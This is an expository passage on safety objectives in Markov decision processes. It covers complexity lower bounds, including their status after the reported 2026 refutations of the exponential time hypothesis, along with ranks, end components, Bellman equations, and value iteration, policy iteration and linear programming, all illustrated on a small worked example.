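One proof starts from the problem of finding a triangle in a graph. The model has a start state and four copies of the graph's vertices. From the start, the agent moves to any vertex in copy 1, follows edges of the graph through copies 2, 3 and 4, and then returns to the start. Each vertex v has a bad set, which contains every vertex in copies 1 and 4 except v. To avoid this set, the agent must enter copy 1 at v and reach v again in copy 4, three edges later, which requires a triangle through v. The agent can therefore avoid at least one of the bad sets exactly when the graph has a triangle.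 An algorithm that improved on k·n² by a fixed power would also improve on n³ by a fixed power for finding triangles. Every action in the model has only one possible outcome, so the bound holds even without chance. A variant that uses binary trees shows that the bound also holds when each bad set has only logarithmically many states.

The other proof uses the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of L zero-one vectors contain a pair, x from the first list and y from the second, with no coordinate where both have a 1. In the model, the agent picks x. The run then moves at random to a coordinate where x has a 1, and from there to a random vector in the second list that also has a 1 at that coordinate, before returning to the start. Each vector in the second list forms a separate bad set. An agent that always picks x avoids y if and only if the two are orthogonal,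 and switching between different choices of x only adds risks. With about log L coordinates, m is about L·log L, so an algorithm that took O(m^(2−ε)) time for some ε > 0 would solve the orthogonal vectors problem faster than L² by a polynomial factor.

The first bound matches k·m on dense models, and the second matches it on sparse models with about as many bad sets as triples. Each depends on an unproved hypothesis, and events in October 2026 affected one of them.

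### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

When Chatterjee and colleagues wrote their paper, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) supported the orthogonal vectors bound. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding values for a logical formula's v variables that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of conditions on single variables, at least one of which must hold. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length at which no algorithm solves the problem in 2^((1−ε)v) time. SETH implies the weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that formulas with clauses of length three require 2^(cv) time for some c > 0.

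Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* refuted ETH with an algorithm that, for every fixed clause length, counts the satisfying assignments in 2^O(v·log log v/√log v) time, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted ETH. Both results have proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow described the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and mentioned the algorithm again a week later, on November 4, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

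The new algorithm doesn't change how much computation it takes to solve formulas in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In theoretical terms, a bound that rests only on SETH has lost its support, though, as Fortnow points out, this doesn't make the bound false.

The quadratic lower bound for safety assumes only the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that no algorithm solves that problem in L^(2−ε) time for any fixed ε > 0. SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture does not imply SETH, so it can still be true if SETH is false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture is still open. For vectors with c·log L coordinates, the best known algorithm takes L^(2−1/O(log c)) time, and this exponent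 tends to 2 as c grows. Chukhin also proves, without any unproven hypothesis, that circuits of any fixed depth need nearly L² gates once the number of coordinates is a large enough power of log L. This result does not apply to algorithms in general.

Satisfiability with no limit on clause length still gives some evidence against an O(m^(2−ε)) algorithm for safety. Given a formula with v variables and d clauses, we split the variables into two halves and list the 2^(v/2) assignments to each half. We turn each assignment into a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. The safety model built from these vectors has on the order of 2^(v/2)·d triples, so an O(m^(2−ε)) algorithm for safety would decide satisfiability in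 2^((1−ε/2)v) time, apart from a polynomial factor in d. A hypothesis by Cygan and colleagues rules this out for unlimited clause length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that this hypothesis remains open.

The replacement for ETH that Brunner and colleagues favour is too weak to help here. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(v^(1−ε)) time, but not one that takes 2^(0.99v). Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a different hypothesis, about a special family of formulas whose clause length grows like log v. The vectors have only polylogarithmically many coordinates, so the safety bound follows, but only against deterministic algorithms. This hypothesis also dates from 2026, so researchers have had little time to try to refute it.

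The k·n² bound assumes that no combinatorial algorithm multiplies Boolean matrices, or equivalently finds triangles, in O(n^(3−ε)) time. It does not depend on any assumption about satisfiability. "Combinatorial" here means avoiding the algebraic methods of fast matrix multiplication. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (Cui, Liu and Woodruff, 2026) gives the fastest combinatorial algorithm known. It improves on n³ by less than any fixed power of n, so the hypothesis has not been refuted.

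The hypothesis would be false without the word "combinatorial", because matrices can be multiplied in n^(2.25+ε) time, according to an OpenAI result that Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The bound therefore does not rule out a faster algebraic method for safety with k bad sets. All known algorithms for these questions on MDPs are combinatorial, according to the planning paper by Chatterjee and colleagues.

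Both lower bounds still have support, but mainly because nobody has found a faster algorithm, which is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2019. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) refuted two other hypotheses on which researchers had built many conditional lower bounds. It did so by lowering the exponents slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

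### When variables describe the states

All the bounds so far express the amount of computation in terms of the number of states and triples. Engineers rarely list these one by one, and instead describe a system by variables, such as a robot's position, its battery level and the status of each door, and by rules for how actions change those variables. A model with v yes-or-no variables has up to 2ᵛ states, so 30 variables can give about a billion. The counter algorithm is still linear in m, but m can be exponential in the length of the description.

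In this form, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Writing out the whole model and running the counter algorithm solves it in exponential time.

We can show that the problem is that hard using a theorem that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981. It shows that every exponential-time computation corresponds to a game in which two players take turns changing a polynomial amount of memory, which polynomially many variables can store. One player tries to reach an accepting configuration and the other tries to prevent it. If we replace the first player's choices with random ones and treat accepting configurations as bad states, the initial state is safe exactly when the computation does not accept.

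No algorithm can find the safe region of every model in time polynomial in the size of the model's description. Unlike the bounds for several bad sets, this one does not depend on an unproved hypothesis, because some problems solvable in exponential time have been proved to require more than polynomial time.

Many models are still regular enough to be manageable. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables, and it stores identical parts only once. The set of all states in which a particular door is open needs a single test, even if it contains 2⁹⁹ states. Programs can compute unions, intersections and predecessors on the diagrams without listing any states. Each round of the safe region construction takes a constant number of these operations, so the whole construction takes O(n) of them.

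Decision diagrams do not always represent sets of states compactly. There are far more sets of states than small diagrams, so most sets need diagrams of nearly exponential size. A diagram's size also depends on the order in which it tests the variables. For example, a diagram that checks whether two blocks of variables hold the same values has linear size if it tests matching variables next to each other, but exponential size if it tests the whole first block before the second.

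The construction can also take many rounds when all the diagrams are small. Suppose the v variables store a number that falls by one at each step, and zero is bad. Every set in the construction then has the form "all numbers above k", which needs a diagram of only about v tests. But each round removes only one number, so the construction takes about a billion rounds with 30 variables.

The classical method for finding maximal end components needs O(N²) set operations. In 2021, Chatterjee, Dvořák, Henzinger and Svozil reduced this to about N^1.5, but their method keeps about √N sets in memory at once. In *INTERLEAVE*, Bansal and Singh (2025) cite an earlier evaluation in which the classical method ran faster than newer algorithms with better theoretical bounds.

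Their own algorithm, INTERLEAVE, keeps the O(N²) bound and saves work differently. It picks a state and computes the set F of states reachable from it. An action outside F that can lead into F cannot belong to any end component, because no path leads back out of F. The classical method finds such actions only after splitting the graph into strongly connected parts, whereas INTERLEAVE deletes them immediately. With a limit of 240 seconds per model, INTERLEAVE solved 19 more of 368 benchmark models than the classical method. On the 149 that both solved, it was 3.81 times faster on average.

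The table summarises the computation required, where N is the number of vertices in the graph form, k is the number of bad sets and b is their total size. All rows except the last two give the number of basic computing steps on an explicit model. Finding the numerical values outside the safe region is a separate task that takes more computation.

| Task | Cost | Limits on improvement |
|---|---|---|
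| Safe region by plain iteration | O(n·m) | Some models need this many steps |
| Safe region by counting actions | O(m) | Optimal up to a constant factor; P-complete |
| Almost-sure reachability | O(min(N², m^1.5)) | No matching lower bound given here |
| Avoiding all of k bad sets | O(m + b) | Must read the input |
| Avoiding some one of k bad sets | O(k·m) | k·n² for combinatorial algorithms, m² under the orthogonal vectors conjecture |
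| Avoiding at least one of k bad sets on every run | Exponential in k by tracking visits | PSPACE-complete |
| Maximal end components by set operations | O(N²), later about N^1.5 operations | Each operation can itself be expensive |
| Safe region with states described by v variables | Exponential in v | EXPTIME-complete, so never polynomial in general |

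## What happens from the states outside the safe region?

Outside the safe region, every policy has a positive probability of entering Bad. A state's rank r, which is 1, 2 and 3 for states 5, 4 and 3 of the example, and the smallest transition probability p give a minimum for this risk:

From a state of rank r, every policy enters Bad within r steps with probability at least p^r.

The proof is by induction on r. A state of rank 0 is already bad, so the probability is 1, which equals p⁰. Suppose the bound holds for all ranks below r, and let s have rank r. Every action in s has a possible outcome of lower rank, so the next state has lower rank with probability at least p, even if the policy picks its action at random. From there, the run enters Bad within r − 1 steps with probability at least p^(r−1), since the induction hypothesis covers policies with memory. The run from s therefore enters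 Bad within r steps with probability at least p · p^(r−1) = p^r.

For state 3, the bound is 0.1³ = 0.001. The true minimum probability of ever entering B from state 3 is 2/11, or about 0.182, roughly 180 times larger. The bound is loose partly because it includes a factor of 0.1 for each of the three steps, even though the move from state 3 to state 4 is certain. Every policy enters B within three steps with probability at least 0.1. The bound also leaves out everything after the third step, when an agent that has returned to state 3 faces the same risk again.

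Still, no bound that depends only on p and r can be better. In a chain of states, suppose each state has one action, which moves the agent one state closer to Bad with probability p and otherwise to a safe state that it never leaves. If p is at most 0.5, then p is the smallest transition probability in this model, and a run from rank r enters Bad with probability exactly p^r.

Ranks also satisfy a simple equation. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, give target states the number 0 and every other state the number

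r(s) = 1 + the maximum over actions a of the minimum of r(s′) over the possible outcomes s′ of a.

With Bad as the target, the solution gives each state outside the safe region its rank and each safe state the value infinity. They prove that this equation has only one solution, whereas the operation on sets in the safe region construction had two fixed points, ∅ and {1, 2}. The added 1 in the equation rules out a second solution. In the example, r(1) = 1 + r(2), so if both numbers were finite, r(2) would be the smaller. But action a in state 2 leads to state 1 or state 2, so r(2) would have to be at least 1 + r(2), which is impossible. Because the solution is unique, anyone can check a list of ranks one state at a time, without repeating the construction.

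### No run stays outside forever

Let R be the largest rank in the model. From any state outside the safe region, the run enters Bad within R steps with probability at least p^R, so it spends those R steps outside both the safe region and Bad with probability at most 1 − p^R. If it is still outside both, the same bound applies to the next R steps. The probability of staying outside both for kR steps is therefore at most

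(1 − p^R)^k,

which tends to zero as k grows. The expected time until the run enters one or the other is at most R/p^R steps. This is 3,000 steps in the example, although no policy there averages more than 40/11, or about 3.6.

The same argument applies when a run enters the safe region and leaves it again, as it does when the agent takes c in state 2. Each time the run is outside both the safe region and Bad, we watch it for R steps, then wait until it is next outside both. The probability that it gets through k such periods without entering Bad is at most (1 − p^R)^k. So with probability one, the run spends only finitely many steps outside both sets and ends in one of them.

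In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues proved a bound of the same form in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. They count levels from all the places where a run can end, which in the example are B and the safe region. States 4 and 5 are then at level 1, because every action there can lead straight to B or the safe region, and state 3 is at level 2. The probability of entering B or the safe region within two steps is therefore at least 0.01.

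This result gives a new description of the safety value:

Val(s) = the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the safe region from s.

This is because, under any policy, a run that avoids Bad ends in the safe region with probability one, so the probability of avoiding Bad is at most the probability of reaching the safe region. Conversely, if a policy reaches the safe region with probability q, we can change it so that, once inside, it always picks an action that stays inside. The new policy avoids Bad with probability q.

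The change is necessary because a policy can reach the safe region and then leave it. For instance, an agent that keeps going round the loop 1, 2, 3 reaches the safe region from state 3 with probability 0.8 but eventually enters B with probability one.

### The connection with end components

The theory of end components gives another proof that every run ends in the safe region or in Bad. Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability one. This is a theorem of de Alfaro, which *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) states in full. If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability one each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so these actions never lead out of the set. The run also keeps returning to every state in the set, so each state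 can reach every other. It follows that a run almost surely stays in one maximal end component from some point on, a result that Brázdil and colleagues use.

An end component with no bad state lies inside the safe region. Since the bad states are absorbing, an end component that contains a bad state consists of that state alone. Every run therefore ends in the safe region or in Bad, as before. The argument with ranks takes a little more work, but it also bounds the time until a run reaches one of them.

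Val(s) is also the highest probability of reaching an end component with no bad state. The safe region can contain states outside these end components. Suppose we add a state 6 to the example, with one action that leads to state 1. State 6 is safe, but it belongs to no end component because no path returns to it. Either target gives the same value, since an agent that stays in the safe region reaches an end component there with probability one.

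### Values of one, zero and in between

States in the safe region have value one. States with no path to the safe region, including the bad states, have value zero. Every other state has a value strictly between zero and one.

If there is no path to the safe region, no policy can reach it, so the value is zero. If there is a path of d steps, the agent can pick the actions along it, and the run then follows the path with probability at least p^d. So for a state of rank r that is d steps from the safe region,

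p^d ≤ Val(s) ≤ 1 − p^r.

For state 3, which is one step from state 1, this gives 0.1 ≤ Val(3) ≤ 0.999. These bounds are too wide to be useful estimates, but they prove that the value is neither zero nor one.

A single backward search finds the states with a positive value. It starts with the safe region and repeatedly adds any state from which some action can lead to the current set. This condition is weaker than those for CPre and UPre. The search never adds a state from Bad because the bad states are absorbing. It handles each triple at most once, so it takes O(m) time, like the algorithm for the safe region.

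In the example, the search starts from {1, 2}. It adds state 3, where action a can lead to state 1, and state 4, where action a can lead to state 2. State 5 leads only to itself and B, so the search never adds it. A run can stay in state 5 for any finite number of steps, but the probability of staying there for k steps is 1/2^k, so the state's value is zero. Only states 3 and 4 still need a calculation.

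If the safe region is empty, every state has value zero, and otherwise some state has value one. The highest value of any state in an MDP is therefore either zero or one, and can't be, say, 0.7. An agent that can't reach the safe region eventually fails with probability one, however small the risk in each state.

### The Bellman equation has too many solutions

To calculate the remaining values, we relate the value of each state to the values of its successors. For every state s outside Bad,

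Val(s) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · Val(s′),

and Val(s) = 0 for every bad state. This is the Bellman equation for safety. The left side is at least as large as the right because the agent can take any action and then play as well as possible from the next state. It is no larger because, after the first action, no policy can do better than the value of the state it has reached.

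For the example, writing x₁ to x₅ for the unknown values and setting the value of B to 0, we get

- x₁ = x₂
- x₂ = max(0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, x₃)
- x₃ = max(0.8·x₁, x₄)
- x₄ = max(0.45·x₂ + 0.45·x₃, 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₅)
- x₅ = 0.5·x₅

Setting every unknown to zero solves all five equations, but this solution is wrong because states 1 and 2 have value one. Multiplying all the true values by the same factor, such as one half, also solves the equations, so there are infinitely many wrong solutions.

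The equations for states 1 and 2 depend on each other. They require the two states to have the same value, but nothing determines that value. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, call such wrong solutions spurious fixpoints and trace them to cyclic dependencies. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that a single state with a self-loop is enough to cause the problem. An iterative algorithm that starts from a wrong solution never leaves it.

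The true value is the greatest solution whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1. To prove this, let x be any such solution, and let the agent always take an action that attains the maximum in the equation for x. Starting from s, the expected value of x after one step, and hence after any number k of steps, equals x(s). Since x is 0 on Bad and at most 1 elsewhere, x(s) is at most the probability that the run has not entered Bad after k steps. As k grows, this probability tends to the policy's probability of avoiding Bad forever, which is at most Val(s).

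If we take x to be Val, the same argument proves that the policy attains the safety value from every state. Since the policy is memoryless and deterministic, this also proves that such a policy is always enough. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to Howard (1960) and Blackwell (1962).

Reachability has the opposite problem, because setting every unknown to one always solves its equation, while the true probabilities are the least solution. Chatterjee and colleagues describe safety as the dual case, in which the probabilities are the greatest solution. The two descriptions are equivalent here, since subtracting every value from one turns a solution of the equation for avoiding B into a solution of the equation for the lowest probability of reaching B.

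### Fixing the safe region makes the solution unique

We already know that every state in the safe region has value 1, so we can substitute that into the Bellman equation. The equation then has only one solution for the remaining states.

Suppose x and y are two solutions and x exceeds y somewhere. Let D be the largest difference x(s) − y(s), and let s be a state where it occurs. Since x and y agree on the safe region and on Bad, s lies outside both. Let a be an action that attains the maximum for x in s. Then x(s) is the average of x over the outcomes of a, and y(s) is at least the average of y over the same outcomes. So D is at most the average of x − y over these outcomes. Since x − y never exceeds D, it must equal D at every one of them.

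One of the outcomes has a lower rank than s. It also lies outside the safe region, since only states outside have a finite rank. Repeating the argument from this state leads to states of lower and lower rank until we reach a bad state. The difference there would have to be D, but x and y are both 0, which is a contradiction. So x never exceeds y, and by symmetry y never exceeds x.

*Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) similarly compares two solutions at a single state to prove uniqueness for Markov chains, after setting the value to zero at states that cannot reach the target. For MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues state the result for the lowest probability of reaching a target. They set the value to zero at states where this probability is zero, which amounts to setting the value to one throughout the safe region in the safety equation.

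They also show that this repair can fail for the highest probability of reaching a target. Suppose an agent can either wait in its current state or toss a fair coin, where heads leads to the target and tails to a dead end. The highest probability is 1/2, but the equation x = max(x, 1/2) holds for every x from 1/2 to 1. Setting the dead end's value to zero does not remove the extra solutions, because the agent's current state is an end component outside both the target and the dead end, and waiting there leaves any assumed value unchanged.

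Val(s) is also a highest probability of reaching a target, the safe region, but this difficulty doesn't arise because every end component with no bad state lies inside the target, leaving none among the unknown states. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) gives the general rule that the Bellman equation has a unique solution when an MDP has no end components. When end components remain, the usual remedy is to merge each maximal one into a single state, as for almost-sure reachability. For the lowest probability of reaching a target, Kohlen and colleagues use a simpler method, merging into one sink all the maximal end components in which the agent can stay forever without reaching the target.

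### Solving the example by hand

Setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 leaves three equations:

- x₃ = max(0.8, x₄)
- x₄ = max(0.45 + 0.45·x₃, 0.5 + 0.5·x₅)
- x₅ = 0.5·x₅

The last equation gives x₅ = 0, so action b in state 4 is worth 0.5. The first equation implies that x₃ is at least 0.8, so action a in state 4 is worth at least 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.81. It is therefore the better choice there. Since x₄ is then at least 0.81, going through state 4 is also better than taking the direct action in state 3, which is worth 0.8. So x₃ = x₄, and both equal a number x that satisfies

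x = 0.45 + 0.45·x.

This gives x = 0.45/0.55 = 9/11, or about 0.818. So Val(3) = Val(4) = 9/11, and the lowest probability of entering B from either state is 2/11.

Going through state 4 reduces the probability of failure from state 3 by one eleventh, from 0.2 to about 0.182. Each time the agent takes a in state 4, the run reaches the safe region with probability 0.45, enters B with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to state 3. Returning doesn't change the agent's chances, because it can try again, so only the ratio of success to failure matters. That ratio is 4.5 to 1 through state 4, compared with 4 to 1 for the direct action.

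The eight memoryless deterministic policies confirm the result.

| Action in 2 | Action in 3 | Action in 4 | Avoids B from 3 | Avoids B from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| a | a | b | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| a | b | a | 9/11 | 9/11 |
| a | b | b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | a or b | a or b | 0 | 0 |

A policy with memory can do better than the direct action but cannot exceed 9/11. If the agent takes b on its first visit to state 3 and a on every later visit, its probability of avoiding B is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.81. If it waits until the third visit to take a, the probability rises to 0.8145. Each further trip through state 4 adds less, and the probabilities approach 9/11.

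The best action can be different if the agent only has to survive for a fixed number of steps. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that the best policy for a finite period can depend heavily on its length. In state 4, action b is better for a single step because it cannot lead straight to B, whereas action a does so with probability 0.1. Action a is better over two steps because its risk remains 0.1, provided that the agent takes b if it returns to state 3, while the risk of action b rises to 0.25 because it may lead to state 5.

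## How is the best probability computed, and how accurately?

The six-state example took only a few lines to solve by hand because only states 3 and 4 needed a calculation. Larger models can have millions of such states, and there are three standard methods for finding their values. Value iteration improves an estimate of the values round by round, policy iteration improves a policy, and linear programming solves for all the values at once.

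Before using any of them, we set the value of every safe state to 1 and the value of every state with no path to the safe region to 0, so that the Bellman equation has only one solution. In the example, this leaves

- x₃ = max(0.8, x₄)
- x₄ = max(0.45 + 0.45·x₃, 0.5)

and the correct answer is 9/11, or about 0.81818, for both states.

### Value iteration from below and from above

Value iteration starts with a guess for each unknown, substitutes the guesses into the right-hand sides of the equations, and repeats with the results. Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, traces the method to Shapley in 1953 and Bellman in 1957. The table shows the results of starting with both guesses at 0 (from below) and with both at 1 (from above).

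| Round | State 3, from below | State 4, from below | State 3, from above | State 4, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.8145 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.8145 | 0.8145 | 0.855 | 0.8348 |
| 6 | 0.8145 | 0.8165 | 0.8348 | 0.8348 |
| 7 | 0.8165 | 0.8165 | 0.8348 | 0.8256 |
| 8 | 0.8165 | 0.8174 | 0.8256 | 0.8256 |

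After k rounds, the numbers from below are the highest probabilities of reaching the safe region within k steps, and the numbers from above are the highest probabilities of not having entered state 5 or B within k steps. The numbers from below never decrease, those from above never increase, and the safety value always lies between them. Both converge to 9/11 because the equations have no other solution.

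If the safe states were not fixed at 1, only the iteration from above would converge to the safety value, and there would be no lower bound for judging how close it was.

Each round takes O(m) arithmetic operations. In the example, the error from above is multiplied by 0.45 every two rounds, because an agent that goes through state 4 returns to state 3 after two steps with probability 0.45. A program can halve the number of rounds here by updating state 4 first and using its new value for state 3 in the same round. This is the Gauss–Seidel variant of value iteration.

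### Why a small change does not prove a small error

The natural rule of stopping when no value changes by more than a small threshold in a round can leave a large error, because a small change may only mean that the iteration is slow. If the error is multiplied by q < 1 in every round, the remaining error is q/(1 − q) times the last change. This makes it equal to the last change for q = 0.5, but 999 times as large for q = 0.999, and q is usually unknown.

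*Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) gives a chain on which the rule fails badly. Suppose a run starts in the middle of a row of states, ten steps from a safe state at the left end and ten from a bad state at the right end. It first moves left or right with probability 1/2 each. Each later step moves it one state further in the same direction with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns it to the start. By symmetry, the value of the starting state is 1/2.

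Value iteration from below gives the starting state a value of 0 for nine rounds and 1/1,024 in the tenth. No other state's value changes in the tenth round, so a program with a stopping threshold of 0.001 stops there and returns 0.001 instead of 0.5. Value iteration from above stops in the same round and returns 0.999. The second error is more dangerous because it reports near-certain safety when the chance of reaching Bad is one half. A program that computes the lowest probability of reaching Bad by iterating from 0 makes this same error.

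More rounds of value iteration correct the answer, but the number needed can be exponential in the number of states. With k steps on each side of the start, a run that leaves the start reaches an end before returning with probability only 1/2^(k−1), so the number of rounds needed grows like 2^k.

PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs that compute probabilities in MDPs, made this kind of error. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran both on a small model whose correct answer is 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the threshold to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497, still off by far more than the threshold.

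### Stopping with a guarantee

Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, runs value iteration from below and from above and stops when the two results differ by at most a chosen ε in every state. The safety value lies between them. After eight rounds in the example, Val(3) lies between 0.8165 and 0.8257.

Computing a result with guaranteed accuracy can take many rounds. On a chain of the kind described above, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 rounds to establish that the value lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. On the model where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration gave a correct answer in both programs but took about 300,000 rounds.

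Kohlen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds, using the levels from the previous section, which count steps back from the places where a run can end. If L is the highest level, the gap is at most ε after

L · ⌈log ε / log(1 − p^L)⌉ rounds.

In the example, L = 2 and p = 0.1, so reaching a gap of one in a million takes at most 2,750 rounds, though it actually takes 32.

A narrow enough interval can give the exact value. In the example, every memoryless deterministic policy gives states 3 and 4 values that are fractions with denominators of at most 100. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/10,000. After 20 rounds, the interval for state 3 is about 0.00008 wide, so 9/11 is the only such fraction in it. On larger models, a program can bound the denominators using the transition probabilities, without listing the policies. Haddad and Monmege include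 a rounding procedure for this purpose.

Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, gets better bounds from the same kind of calculation. For a fixed policy and a number of steps k, it tracks two probabilities for each unknown state s:

- x(s), the probability that the run reaches the safe region within k steps
- y(s), the probability that the run is still among the unknown states after k steps.

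Let u be the largest value of any unknown state under this policy, and let s be a state with that value. Then u ≤ x(s) + y(s)·u, because a run that is still undecided succeeds later with probability at most u. Rearranging gives u ≤ x(s)/(1 − y(s)). The same argument with the smallest value gives a lower bound, so every unknown value lies between the smallest and largest ratios x(s)/(1 − y(s)) over the unknown states.

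In the example, suppose the agent takes b in state 3 and a in state 4. After two steps from either state, the run has reached the safe region with probability 0.45 and is still undecided with probability 0.45. Both ratios are 0.45/0.55 = 9/11, so the bounds coincide and the method gives the exact answer after two rounds.

When the agent has a choice, the best actions for the first k steps depend on the values of the undecided states. The algorithm therefore tracks the value below which its choices might no longer be the best, and never lowers its upper bound below it. In the example, this value is 0.8, the value of taking the direct action in state 3. Since 9/11 is larger, the bound can drop to 9/11. Quatmann and Katoen tested the method on 130 combinations of model and question, and report that it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

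Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and Kaminski introduced in 2020, iterates only from below and then guesses an upper bound. In the example, the lower bounds for states 3 and 4 are both 0.81 after three rounds. If we guess 0.82 as an upper bound for both states, the equations give 0.82 for state 3 and 0.819 for state 4. Neither number exceeds the guess, so further rounds cannot raise them. They converge to the only solution, so the solution is at most 0.82 for both states. A guess of 0.815 fails this test because the equation for state 4 gives about 0.817, which exceeds the guess. The algorithm then has to continue iterating or try a larger guess. Interval iteration needs twelve rounds to bring its upper bound for state 3 below 0.82.

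### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, computes the exact values of a policy, switches to any actions that do better under those values, and repeats until no switch helps.

Suppose the agent starts by taking action a in states 3 and 4. This policy is worth 0.8 in state 3 and 0.81 in state 4. In state 3, action b leads to state 4, which is worth 0.81, so the agent switches to b. In state 4, action b is worth only 0.5, so the agent keeps a. The new policy is worth 9/11 in both states. The alternatives are worth only 0.8 in state 3 and 0.5 in state 4, so the method stops. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they are the safety values.

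Each switch raises at least one state's value and lowers none, so no policy can occur twice and the method always stops. It gives exact answers if computed with exact fractions. Each round solves a system of up to n linear equations, which takes about n³ operations by the standard method. Here too, we need to fix the safe states' values first, because the equations alone may not determine them.

Ye describes policy iteration as remarkably successful in practice, but it can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Melekopoglou and Condon showed this in 1994 for several variants that change the action in one state at a time. Fearnley proved it in 2010 for the version that in each round changes the action in every state where a better one exists, on models where the agent maximises a total or average reward.

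### Linear programming

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression, subject to linear inequalities. For the example, the program is to minimise x₃ + x₄ subject to

- x₃ ≥ 0.8
- x₃ ≥ x₄
- x₄ ≥ 0.45 + 0.45·x₃
- x₄ ≥ 0.5.

Each inequality corresponds to one action and requires the state to be worth at least as much as that action. In general, the program minimises the sum of x(s) over the unknown states, subject to

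x(s) ≥ the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

for every unknown state s and every action a in it, with the safe states fixed at 1 and the value-zero states at 0.

Any numbers that satisfy the inequalities pass the test used in optimistic value iteration, so each is at least the corresponding safety value. The safety values also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the smallest numbers that do. In the example, the second and third inequalities give x₃ ≥ 0.45 + 0.45·x₃, so x₃ is at least 9/11.

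Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the unknowns of the dual are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action. For a run that starts in state 3, write f₃ₐ, f₃ᵦ, f₄ₐ and f₄ᵦ for these numbers, where the subscript gives the state and the action. The dual is to maximise the probability of reaching the safe region,

0.8·f₃ₐ + 0.45·f₄ₐ + 0.5·f₄ᵦ,

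subject to f₃ₐ + f₃ᵦ = 1 + 0.45·f₄ₐ and f₄ₐ + f₄ᵦ = f₃ᵦ, with no negative numbers. The two equations count the visits to each state. At the optimum, the agent takes b in state 3 and a in state 4 an expected 20/11 times each, and the probability of success is 0.45 × 20/11 = 9/11. The actions with positive numbers give the best policy.

### How many operations are enough?

Khachiyan showed with the ellipsoid method that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. This makes linear programming safer in the worst case than value iteration or the slow variants of policy iteration. But the bound on the running time also depends on the number of digits in the input. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers make each arithmetic operation slower and increase the number of operations the method may need.

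An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it performs is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and inequalities, however many digits the input numbers have. The numbers it handles along the way must also stay reasonably short. For a safety problem, changing a probability from 0.1 to 0.1000000001 therefore cannot increase the bound on the number of operations.

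For decades, the best results of this kind covered MDPs with a discount factor γ, where a reward t steps in the future counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one. In 2010, Ye proved that policy iteration and a standard version of the simplex method are strongly polynomial for any fixed γ below 1. If q is the total number of state-action pairs, both stop within

n(q − n)/(1 − γ) · log(n²/(1 − γ)) iterations.

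The proof shows that after every n/(1 − γ) · log(n²/(1 − γ)) iterations, at least one more non-optimal action has permanently disappeared from the policy. At most q − n such actions exist, which gives the bound. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick later improved the bound for policy iteration to q/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)). *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives faster exact algorithms that combine approximate values with exact evaluations of individual policies.

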